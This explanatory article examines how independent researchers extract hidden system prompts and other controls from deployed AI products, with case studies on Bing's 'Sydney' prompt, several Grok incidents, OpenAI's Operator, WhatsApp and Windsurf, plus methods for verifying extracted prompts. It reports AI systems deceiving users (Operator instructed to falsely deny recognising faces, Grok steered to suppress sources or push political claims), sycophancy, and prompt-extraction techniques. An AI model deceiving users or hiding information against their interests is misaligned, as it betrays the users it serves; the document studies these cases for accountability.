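# Reverse engineering of deployed AI by independent researchers, and what it does for accountability

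## What AI companies configure out of sight, and how outsiders come to see it

Reverse engineering of deployed AI means trying to work out, from the outside, how an AI product in public use operates, with little more to study than the product itself. The people who do this are academics, journalists, students and hobbyists. They are usually called independent researchers, meaning that they don't work for the product's developer, hold a contract with it or answer to it. They have recovered hidden instructions from chatbots, lists of forbidden words from filters and whole models from phones. Some of these findings led companies to change their products. Researchers also risk being banned or sued for this work.

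Researchers have something to recover because an AI product is much more than the model inside it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. The developer surrounds it with instructions, filters, switches and ordinary software, little of which shows on the screen. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rulebook describes "the model, not the entire product", and that the product also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

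In a hypothetical case, an online kitchen shop puts a shopping assistant on its website, using a model it rents access to from an AI company. A customer asks for the cheapest kettle, and the assistant suggests one at £60, although the shop stocks another at £25. Someone at the shop has told the assistant to hide the cheaper products, and nothing on the page shows this.

### The layers between the model and the user

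The shop would most likely give that order in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. A system prompt sets the assistant's name and manner, the tools it may use, the format of its replies and when it should refuse. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes these texts as "closer to configuration files than value statements". An employee can write an instruction in ordinary English, and new conversations will start with it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) stresses that a company can change a prompt instantly by editing the text, without retraining the model or writing new code.

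The instructions a model receives may come from more than one company. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), separates system messages, which only OpenAI writes, from developer messages, which come from the business building on the model, and from user messages. When they conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Users may not know that system and developer messages exist, and the business may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain, or whether there are any. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls this arrangement a "prompt stack" and notes that a single reply can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see one another's. In ordinary speech, "system prompt" covers everything in the stack above the user's messages. The shop's sentence about kettles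 ranks below anything the AI company has written, and the customer sees neither. OpenAI has revised the rulebook since the 2025 edition, and in October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

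Developers have respectable reasons for keeping prompts private. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, a proposal for auditing system prompts, call the secrecy "partly legitimate" because it protects design choices from competitors and hinders prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text is disguised as instructions to the model. Neumann and colleagues add that users who can read the safety rules can look for ways round them. These reasons don't apply to the sentence about kettles, which would be of no use to an attacker, but a developer that keeps its prompt private hides that sentence along with the rest. Lin and colleagues write that users then often can't tell whether a system has been instructed to put the company's interests above theirs. Neumann and colleagues surveyed a small sample of 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted to know more about the prompts behind the products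 they use.

Other controls sit outside the model. A blocklist is a list of words, names or topics that a product refuses or suppresses by a fixed rule. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a message for, say, threats or sexual content, and the product stops any message whose score is too high. Either can act on the user's message before the model receives it, or on the reply before the user sees it. The 2025 Model Spec mentions that OpenAI may block specific requests and watch for unusual activity, but treats both as outside its scope. Companies have a reason to keep blocklists secret, because anyone who read a published one would know which spellings to avoid. Publishing a list that contains the names of real people may also reveal a dispute that the company would rather keep quiet. But the same secrecy would also hide a political or commercial ban.

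Routing means sending a user's request to a different model from the one the user chose. A developer may do it to save money, to handle busy periods, or to pass a sensitive conversation to a more cautious model. Publishing the routing rule would reveal something about costs to competitors and let users phrase their messages to avoid the more cautious model. It would also show paying customers how often the reply comes from a model other than the one named on the screen.

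Many apps also fetch settings from the developer's server each time they start. The developer can use these remote settings to turn a feature on for one customer in a hundred, compare two versions of a page, or shut off something faulty without asking anyone to install an update. Companies have reason to keep these settings secret, because their names often reveal unannounced products and because an experiment can fail if participants know which group they are in. Two people studying the same app on the same day may therefore find that it works differently for each of them.

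Finally, some models run on phones, laptops and cars instead of the developer's servers. These small models transcribe speech, sort photographs or monitor the road. They respond faster than a distant server, work without a connection and can keep personal data on the device. But the customer then has the file that contains the model. A competitor could reuse a model that may have been expensive to train, and an attacker with a copy can spend as long as they like searching for inputs that fool it. Developers therefore often encrypt these files.

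Customers can't easily tell these layers apart. The £25 kettle may be missing because of the system prompt, because its brand is on a blocklist, because routing passed the question to a weaker model that searched the catalogue badly, or because the shop had switched on a "premium first" setting for half its visitors, including this customer. Neumann and colleagues warn that people may attribute a prompt's effects to the model itself. A customer who has never heard of system prompts will probably conclude that the assistant is bad at finding kettles. Researchers face a similar problem, because finding nothing wrong in the system prompt does not rule out the other layers.

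### Extraction, reverse engineering and their neighbours

In extraction, an outsider recovers a text, list, model or setting that the developer did not publish. Reverse engineering is the broader activity of working out how a finished product operates by studying it. Obtaining the shop's system prompt, for example, is extraction. A researcher can also reverse-engineer a rule without obtaining any of its text, for instance by asking the assistant several hundred questions and inferring that it has a rule against naming any product under £40.

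Researchers draw their findings from three broad sources. The first is the product's answers, because a model can repeat text it has received. The second is code delivered to users, because an app, a web page or a car puts part of the developer's work on equipment the developer does not control. The third is the product's behaviour, which researchers observe to infer rules that nobody outside the company has read.

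The press often calls any text that gets out a leak, and so do some researchers. Most of the "leaked" prompts that Patsakis and colleagues took from public collections had been extracted, or reconstructed by volunteers. In an insider leak, an employee or contractor with authorised access passes material on, usually against a duty of confidence. Lin and colleagues cite an example of each: internal guidelines leaked from Meta, and exposed prompts from xAI's chatbot Grok. The two kinds of disclosure can provide different evidence. An insider at the shop could hand over the memo that explains why the cheap kettles had to disappear, whereas the product contains only the instruction.

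An official prompt is one that the developer has published itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, posts system prompts for its own apps in its public documentation. Nobody has to prove that an official prompt is authentic, but the developer decides how much of the working text to include. An extracted text can also become official. Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that an outsider extracted a statement of values from a Claude model, and that Anthropic first confirmed the text and then published it in full.

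Tests that observe only outputs are closer to reverse engineering, and the difference is small. An auditor might ask the shop's assistant for a cheap kettle a thousand times and report that it named the £25 model twice. That finding describes what the product does, which is enough for some purposes, but it does not show whether anyone intended the result. The test becomes reverse engineering when the researcher uses the same observations to argue that the assistant follows a particular hidden rule.

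Security researchers also use the term "model extraction" for a different practice, in which a company questions a rival's model on a large scale and trains a substitute on the replies. This produces a competing model but may tell the public nothing about how the original treats people. Extraction for public scrutiny can start the same way, most clearly when a model is stored on a device. The difference is whether the person then uses the recovered file to study the model's errors or to make a cheap imitation.

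### From a finding to accountability

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats accountability as the ultimate aim of transparency, and defines accountability as settling who is responsible for what an AI system does. Extraction provides some transparency without the developer's consent, but a finding leads to accountability only if it goes through five steps: recovery, verification, publication, a response by the developer or an authority, and lasting change.

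Suppose a researcher recovers the instruction "If asked for the cheapest item, offer the premium range and do not mention cheaper stock" from a shop's chatbot. On its own, this is weak evidence, because language models can produce convincing accounts of instructions they never received. A researcher who already suspects the shop will find it harder to notice when this happens.

Outsiders have to verify that the text is genuine and, separately, that the product acts on it. If strangers working independently recover the same wording, it is less likely to be made up. Comparing the assistant's suggestions with the shop's own catalogue shows whether customers are in fact missing the cheap kettle. Both checks are needed because a model may ignore a genuine instruction; in their review of research and policy, Neumann and colleagues caution that controlling the text of a prompt does not guarantee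 control of the behaviour. The date also matters, because the shop can delete the sentence in a minute and anyone who checks the next day will not find it.

Once a researcher publishes a hidden instruction, others can test the finding, and the researcher has to say what is wrong with the instruction. Shops routinely steer customers, and the 2025 Model Spec includes an acceptable example, an assistant for an "Acme store" instructed not to bring up other shops and to steer questions about them back to Acme's products. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, allows a business to restrict what Claude discusses, but not to turn Claude against users by having it deceive them in ways they would object to or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. By default, Claude should also be willing to tell users what it cannot help with,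 even if it cannot say why. By that standard, an order to show the premium range first is ordinary salesmanship, while an order to conceal the cheaper kettle from a customer who has asked for it looks like deception. The best argument for recovering the wording of instructions, rather than only counting outputs, is that these two orders could produce much the same sales figures and only their wording separates them.

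The shop may deny the finding, apologise, or blame the AI company. The AI company may act against the shop. Businesses that build on Claude, for example, must accept Anthropic's usage policies and so take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. A consumer-protection authority may question both companies. Much depends on whether the finding contradicts a promise someone has already made. OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, so a researcher who found the kettle sentence there could quote that promise. The promise does not apply on the shop's website, and neither does the 2025 Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue or "upsell", which names OpenAI and other model providers but not retailers.

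Lasting change is the hardest step to confirm from outside. Deleting the sentence solves the problem only if it stays deleted and the shop does not get the same result through another layer, such as by dropping cheap kettles from the list of products the assistant can search. Neumann and colleagues point out that several parties can alter a prompt at any time without users seeing it. A published prompt, a new clause in the AI company's policies, or regular inspections would last longer than the news coverage. Lin and colleagues propose regular inspections by independent auditors, who would review system prompts before release, keep the text confidential and certify those that pass. Such an auditor could have caught the kettle sentence before any customer met it, if the shop submitted the prompt it actually used.

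## What individual system-prompt extractions exposed

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to repeat the instructions that Microsoft had placed ahead of every conversation. chichi0513 (2026), in *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure*, recounts that Ars Technica reported on the text and verified it at the time. The text contained the assistant's internal codename, Sydney, a ban on telling users that name, and rules on how the assistant should introduce itself and what limits it should observe. The secret was trivial, but users could now see that Microsoft steered a flagship product with a list of rules in ordinary English, and that at least one rule existed to keep something from them.

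Later cases had higher stakes, and several of the most serious involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Besides its app and website, Grok has an account on X, formerly Twitter, where it publicly answers anyone who tags it in a thread. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes X users asking Grok to settle their arguments. When xAI changes the account's instructions, a large audience sees the effect within hours.

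In December 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant text that made Grok answer one person, or users in one country, differently from everyone else. Rehberger had spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about this and related faults before the company closed all his reports as "Informational". Willison (2025), a programmer who logs system prompts on his blog, concluded that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously.

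### Grok and the sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days, users asked it who spreads the most misinformation on X and found something odd in its "Think" display, which shows the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reported, the reasoning included an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Users posted screenshots. These were good evidence but not proof, since a model can misstate its own instructions, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) at first reported the finding with the words "if confirmed". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it the same day.

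*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) collected the chief engineer's explanations. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and he wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point". He considered the episode a success, saying that "the system is working as it should".

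He was partly right, because outsiders did catch the sentence quickly. xAI had not ordered Grok to hide its prompt, and Babuschkin said this was deliberate, because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. He later deleted the post, which Willison quotes. But if his account is right, one employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without a colleague reading them first. Users had established what the instruction was, but everything they knew about its origin came from xAI, which the instruction had embarrassed, and nobody outside the company could check who wrote it or why.

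The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) found that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. That is a guess, because a chatbot's answers also change when its developer updates the model for unrelated reasons or when its searches return different pages. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about those other controls.

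### "White genocide" and the first published prompts

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly promoted. It discussed farm murders when one user asked about a baseball player's salary and when another posted a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder. Other newsrooms reproduced it. The replies stopped within hours, and many disappeared from X.

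This time people noticed the chatbot's behaviour before anyone had seen any of the prompt text. Two computer scientists told 404 Media, a technology news site, that the most likely cause was the system prompt, since editing it is a quick way to change a chatbot's output for someone who doesn't care what else breaks. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, an expert named Riedl discussed two other possible causes, a badly judged round of extra training and a more direct adjustment to the model's internals, like the one Anthropic once used to make a version of Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. He said of the second, "One doesn't do that by accident". Outsiders could tell from the replies alone that something had changed, but not whether it was the prompt, the training or the internals.

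The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked Grok what had happened, and it replied with text that it presented as its altered instructions. The Decoder, which reproduced the text as Grok's own account, reported that the instructions called for broad scepticism towards "mainstream narratives", and suggested that this might explain why Grok went on to question whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. Platformer told its readers not to rely on the text, because chatbots invent things, "Grok in particular". That caution was justified, because Grok had spent the day talking about South Africa while users accused it of following secret orders, and it could easily have invented instructions that fitted the accusation.

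xAI settled part of the question itself. In a statement that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes, the company said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". So the cause was the prompt, and the slant was the purpose of the edit and not a side effect. The statement did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo strongly suspected Musk and set out his movements that day in some detail, but conceded that it had no proof.

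The company promised to set up a review process that employees could not bypass, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and anyone can see each edit. xAI still lists the collection as covering both its chat assistant and the bot on X. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* noted that an early version described Grok as "extremely skeptical". That wording fits the tone of what Grok had told Tufekci, but it doesn't confirm the part about South Africa.

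This decision followed three months in which users read Grok's reasoning, tested its answers and accused xAI of meddling, though no extraction directly forced it. Afterwards, outsiders could compare an official prompt with the product's behaviour.

### The wording before the antisemitic posts of July 2025

That comparison mattered within two months. On Friday 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend xAI added a line to the prompt saying that replies "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. Another line instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", attaching antisemitic stereotypes to a stranger's surname and recommending Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's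 AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line within about a day and stopped the account from posting text. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

Because the line was public, many journalists and programmers connected it to the posts immediately. Willison first guessed that this line and the one about the media had caused the problem. Others doubted that such a mild sentence could have that effect. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar. He quoted Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a much larger edit two days earlier that removed warnings about trusting posts on X and search results. Mowshowitz thought xAI had probably also retrained the model. He also passed on reports that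 only the public account had gone wrong, while the private version of Grok behaved normally. That counts against a fault in the model alone, which would probably have appeared in both.

xAI published its own explanation on 12 July, and it blamed different sentences. The company said it had run experiments, including "ablations", which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matters, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions. Willison reproduced them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging. On xAI's account, these led Grok to agree with whatever came before it in a thread, hate speech included. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot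 posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that the faulty code had been live for 16 hours. The apology attributed its presence to an "unintended action" and, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* records, stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

Willison then looked for the "not afraid to offend" sentence in the published history and could not find it. Two months after promising to publish its prompts, xAI had been running a public account on instructions that were missing from its published files. He blamed a manual process that was "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged the company to update the files automatically whenever it changed a live prompt. Outsiders had spent days debating the wrong text and knew about the right one only because xAI disclosed it.

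It is unclear how far to trust that disclosure. xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments, and an obsolete instruction added by mistake is a less embarrassing explanation than a policy the company had chosen and posted publicly. But the explanation also required xAI to admit that its published prompts were incomplete, which a company inventing an excuse would probably have avoided. The edits after the incident are easier to interpret, and they indicate that xAI wanted to keep some form of the "politically incorrect" line. Neumann and colleagues traced the edits through the public files. xAI deleted the line on 9 July, and on 12 July, the date of its explanation, added a version saying that a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated".

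The same week, Grok 4's behaviour suggested a hidden instruction that may never have existed. Users of the model, which xAI released on 9 July, noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject such as Israel and Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering. After the February and May incidents, it was easy to believe that the prompt told Grok to consult Musk. xAI said that the model had arrived at this behaviour itself, reasoning that an AI has no opinions and, because it knew xAI had made it, looking for what the company or Musk had said. The instruction that could be recovered in this case was the one xAI added as a fix, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

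A smaller false alarm concerned Grok 4 Heavy, a version for subscribers paying $300 a month. An anonymous user reported that it refused to show its prompt, which looked like a retreat from Babuschkin's promise of openness. Willison published the report, then added two corrections. The screen might have failed to display certain formatting marks, and the fragments that appeared might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok prompt.

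### The companion personas

In August 2025 the Grok website exposed the prompts for its companions, characters users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* first reported the exposure. The characters included Ani, an anime-style romantic partner; a doctor; a therapist; and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt began by calling it "a crazy conspiracist", described it as spending its time on extremist message boards and video channels, and ended with an instruction to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

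This text came directly from xAI's website, so it is better evidence of what xAI wrote than anything Grok told Tufekci in May. But it doesn't show how the characters behaved or what they did to anyone. *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, gives "realized harm" as the reason for its classification. An AI system generated that reasoning, and the prompts don't support it.

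xAI could also answer that a person who picks a conspiracy theorist from a menu gets roughly what they asked for. This works for the conspiracist and, for adults at least, for the foul-mouthed comedian. It works much less well for the therapist. The visible page warned that Grok was "not a therapist" and recommended professional help, while the hidden prompt, as iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025) reported, had it respond as though it were a real authority on mental health. A user who read the warning would have learned the opposite of what xAI had instructed, and only the recovered text reveals the contradiction.

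The exposure does not seem to have changed much. When Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17, it still found conspiracy, "unhinged" and therapist modes available. Its January 2026 assessment rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

### Prompts at OpenAI and Windsurf

Extractions from other companies' products have produced fewer scandals, but some of the instructions raise harder questions than Grok's. In January 2025 Rehberger obtained the prompt for Operator, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks in a web browser. Most of it protected the user. Operator had to ask for confirmation before a purchase or deletion, and to ignore instructions on web pages, which an attacker might have written. The rules on photographs were stranger, because if the model recognised a person it "MUST just say that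 you don't know who they are" and did not need to explain the policy.

OpenAI has a good reason to stop a widely available product from naming strangers in photographs. But it instructed Operator to say something false when a refusal would have protected the stranger equally well. This would violate Anthropic's rule that Claude should admit what it can't help with. No test of Operator's answers would have revealed the instruction, because a model that can't recognise a face gives the same reply as one told to deny recognising it.

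In April 2025 ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, after what Platformer called "a silent behind-the-scenes update" to GPT-4o, its underlying model at the time. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used "updates to the system prompt to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", as quoted by Neumann and colleagues. Most users would have supported the purpose of this emergency change.

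In August 2025 Willison came across what looked like OpenAI's own layer of the prompt stack. GPT-5 gave the current date through the API, the connection that businesses use to build their own products, even though he had not sent it. It still did so when he added his own instruction to answer in French. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the hidden text, including a setting of 3 out of 10 for how wordy answers should be. Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but when he asked GPT-5 about its wordiness setting, it answered "about 3/10". This is weak evidence, since the answer came from the same model. The contents were harmless, but Willison objected that OpenAI had not documented them, because he wanted to know everything that was going into a model he was paying to use.

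An extracted prompt can be authentic and still mislead readers about a product if no live feature uses it. In February 2025, a prompt circulated from Windsurf, a coding tool made by Codeium. It told the model that it was a programmer who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment", that its predecessor had been killed for careless work, and that it would earn a billion dollars for doing the job well. Willison confirmed that the text was in his own copy of Windsurf. Andy Zhang, an engineer at the company, replied "oops" and said the text was for research and wasn't used in any live feature.

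### Cases from 2026

The instruction most like Grok's from February 2025 came to light in October 2026 in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* that the service's chatbot had hidden instructions to avoid the subject. Companies give their human staff similar orders, and few people expect support staff to volunteer criticism of their employer. But a person who asks an assistant about a messaging service's privacy may be deciding whether to trust the service with their messages. An omission then benefits the company at the expense of that person, who cannot notice it.

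OpenAI keeps the instructions for Codex, its coding assistant, in publicly readable code, so no one had to extract them. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an odd line from them: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. If a stranger had posted that line as a leak, many people would have dismissed it as a model's invention. The likely explanation is that the model had a habit of bringing up goblins and someone at OpenAI wrote the line to stop it.

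Anthropic's prompts contain similar fixes. Its prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". When Willison compared it with the prompt for Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, he found that Anthropic had removed the instruction, presumably because the newer model no longer overused those words. Anthropic had also removed a reminder that Donald Trump was president, since the newer model's training data covered his return to office.

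Anthropic publishes these prompts, so Willison was comparing official texts. He found that they left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, such as searching the web, looking through past conversations or fetching the weather. He considers those descriptions arguably more useful than the rest to anyone who wants to get the most from the product. Claude gave him a list of 23 tools when he asked. The omission was not sinister. In July 2025, xAI had also published less than Grok received, but while users could fill Anthropic's gap by asking Claude, xAI's stayed hidden until the company explained a serious failure.

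### Intention and careless drafting

Someone deliberately wrote nearly every sentence in a system prompt, but accountability depends on whether they intended the effect that users object to. The wording is better evidence of that intent in some cases than in others.

An extracted prompt is the best evidence of intent when the instruction has only one plausible use. An order to ignore sources that accuse two named men of spreading misinformation protects those men, and it is hard to think of an innocent purpose for it. The reported WhatsApp instruction is close to this, although ordinary corporate caution could explain it. The evidence for the May 2025 change is stronger, because xAI itself said that the edit directed Grok towards a particular political answer. In all of these cases the text, or the company's description of it, shows that a person intended the slant, but not that the company's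 leaders did. xAI blamed a lone employee in February and an unnamed person in May, and no recovered prompt could have confirmed or refuted either account.

Operator's rule about faces was just as deliberate, but it served people outside the conversation. Its fault was that it required a false answer. The writer may have chosen that deliberately, or may have wanted a short reply and not considered that it would be untrue. The intent behind the Grok therapist is ambiguous in the same way. The company might have paired a bold character with a cautious disclaimer to benefit from both, or one team might have written the character and another the disclaimer without reading each other's work.

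Windsurf's cancer story is the clearest case of carelessness, a leftover that nobody removed before the product shipped. The July 2025 Grok incident was partly deliberate and partly careless. xAI meant Grok to be less deferential to polite opinion, and the line it restored on 12 July is good evidence of that, but nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone wanted praise for Hitler. The instruction to mirror the tone of a thread was badly drafted by people who hadn't tested it against the network's actual users, including the neo-Nazi accounts that were goading the bot. Carelessness is a weak defence, since the company had already had two scandals over the same prompt in five months, but it is a different charge from the one that fits February.

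A court deciding a question of intent has been able to establish who wrote the system prompts and why. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Shanghai in which judges sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison after finding that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model so that it would produce prohibited content for profit.

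## Whether extracted prompts are genuine, and what they contain

A language model produces an invented instruction the same way it produces a real one, by predicting which words are likely to come next. Many prompts, real and fake, are already online for it to imitate. A reply that looks like a system prompt may therefore be an accurate copy, a complete invention or a mixture, and readers can't tell which from its style.

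In December 2022, the tech writer Shawn Wang extracted what looked like the prompts for almost all the functions of the writing assistant in Notion, a service for notes and documents, within two hours. The Decoder reported that, according to a Notion developer, some of the prompts were exact, but the model had rearranged parts of others and made some parts up. Without the developer's comment, nobody outside Notion could have told which sentences were real.

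In early 2024, Dylan Patel posted what he said was ChatGPT's prompt, and the post drew close to two million views. The text banned summaries of more than 80 words, allowed the model to make up recipes, and required it to vary the race and gender of people in its pictures. It seemed to explain why many users thought ChatGPT had got worse. In *ChatGPT prompt speculations*, Card describes trying to repeat the result over several weeks and getting a fairly stable text without any of those lines, as others did too. Even the video that Patel posted as evidence showed the milder version.

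Card considers several explanations for why nobody could reproduce some of the lines. The model may have varied its answer at random, or OpenAI may have changed the prompt or tried different versions on different users. Someone may have planted fake prompts on the web for the model to learn, though Card thinks this unlikely. Card thinks people most likely made the lines up. Similar ones had appeared on Reddit the previous October. These lines were the ones that had made the post popular, though failing to reproduce a text doesn't prove that it is fake.

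### Repetition, confirmation and behaviour

The easiest check is to extract the text again in a new conversation. Model output is partly random, so a hallucinated prompt tends to change between attempts, while a copied one stays much the same. Richard Weiss used this check in late 2025 while studying Claude Opus 4.5 on its release date. He was used to Claude models hallucinating sections of their system prompts, but Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" that seemed unusually specific. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark.

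The document Weiss recovered was about 14,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. The ten matching replies were good evidence of a fixed text, but Claude had wrongly presented the section as part of its system prompt. Anthropic had used the document in training. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports Weiss's view that the text was "compressed" into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

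Repetition also can't rule out a fake prompt that the model learned from the web, or a decoy planted by the developer. Users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, raised the possibility of a decoy in August 2025, when an alleged GPT-5 prompt circulated that told the model to avoid phrases such as "Would you like me to". TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reported that the users also doubted whether anyone could reproduce the text, and did not settle whether it was genuine.

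Willison had seen the soul document but didn't write about it until 2 December 2025, when Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it. She wrote that it was "based on a real document" that the company had trained Claude on, and that most of the extracted versions were "pretty faithful" though not always completely accurate. This established the document's existence and purpose, but not the accuracy of any particular sentence, which a critic would need to establish before quoting it against the company. Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. By then it had over 35,000 tokens, as Willison noted, about two and a half times as many as Weiss had recovered. Askell had said in December that the document was still changing, so a sentence that appears only in Weiss's version may be an extraction error or something Anthropic later cut.

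A developer's confirmation is the best evidence an outsider is likely to get, but developers choose when to give it. Anthropic had little reason to disown a thoughtful document about its model's character, whereas a shop accused of hiding cheap kettles would have strong reason to deny the instruction. The shop's denial would therefore be much weaker evidence than an admission. A confirmed prompt may also not be in use, as with the Windsurf prompt about a mother's cancer treatment.

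Researchers can also test whether a product behaves as though it had the recovered prompt. Levin and colleagues designed a statistical test in 2025 to catch companies using someone else's prompt without permission, and Kröger and Barkett adapted it in *Don't Change My View* (2025) to detect political or religious steering. The tester repeatedly asks the same questions of a model with a known prompt and of the suspect product. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists on each side and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the two sides many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

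Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4, comparing xAI's published prompt with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. With only five general questions, the test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. But all 37 used the same rewritten prompt. The test may also be too sensitive for authenticating extracted prompts. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable difference, so a genuine prompt with a few miscopied words could fail. The test also assumes that the same model is running on both sides, which outsiders often can't confirm. The test is better suited to monitoring one product for unannounced changes, though it doesn't show what has changed or whether the change matters.

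### The public collections

Many extracted prompts end up in collections that volunteers keep on GitHub. Pliny (2025) introduces one of them, *CL4R1T4S*, with a warning that anyone who uses an AI without knowing its system prompt is "talking to a shadow-puppet". Pliny asks contributors for the model's name or version, but for the date only "if known", and notes on context are optional. This is enough for a curious reader but too little for someone who wants to hold a company to the wording of a prompt, because the company can reply that the text is old or came from a test. A more useful record would include the date, the type of account, the country, the features switched on, and how many attempts failed to produce the same text.

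Lin and colleagues audited 88 prompts from six collections and asked the maintainers how they check what they publish. The maintainers said they repeat extractions in separate chats and look for inconsistencies. For each prompt, Lin and colleagues then searched the other collections for a prompt from the same product, and they found one for 50 of the 88. They measured the overlap between the two texts as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length. The overlap was above 70% for 22 of the 50 prompts and at least 99% for eight. The other 38 prompts had only one source.

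Low overlap is weak evidence of forgery. One collection's file for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters, and another's has 237,000 because it includes full tool specifications. Even if the longer file contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap could not exceed 60%. Lin and colleagues treat high overlap as confirmation that nobody fabricated the text, but people who maintain separate collections can copy the same file from each other or from a third person. Agreement is much stronger evidence when each collector has recovered the text themselves, and the overlap percentages can't show whether that happened.

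### What the prompts are made of

In September 2026, Patsakis and colleagues published an analysis of 407 prompts from 62 companies. They had gathered the prompts from four collections that June and July. Volunteers had extracted or reconstructed 376 of them, and the other 31 were official prompts from Anthropic.

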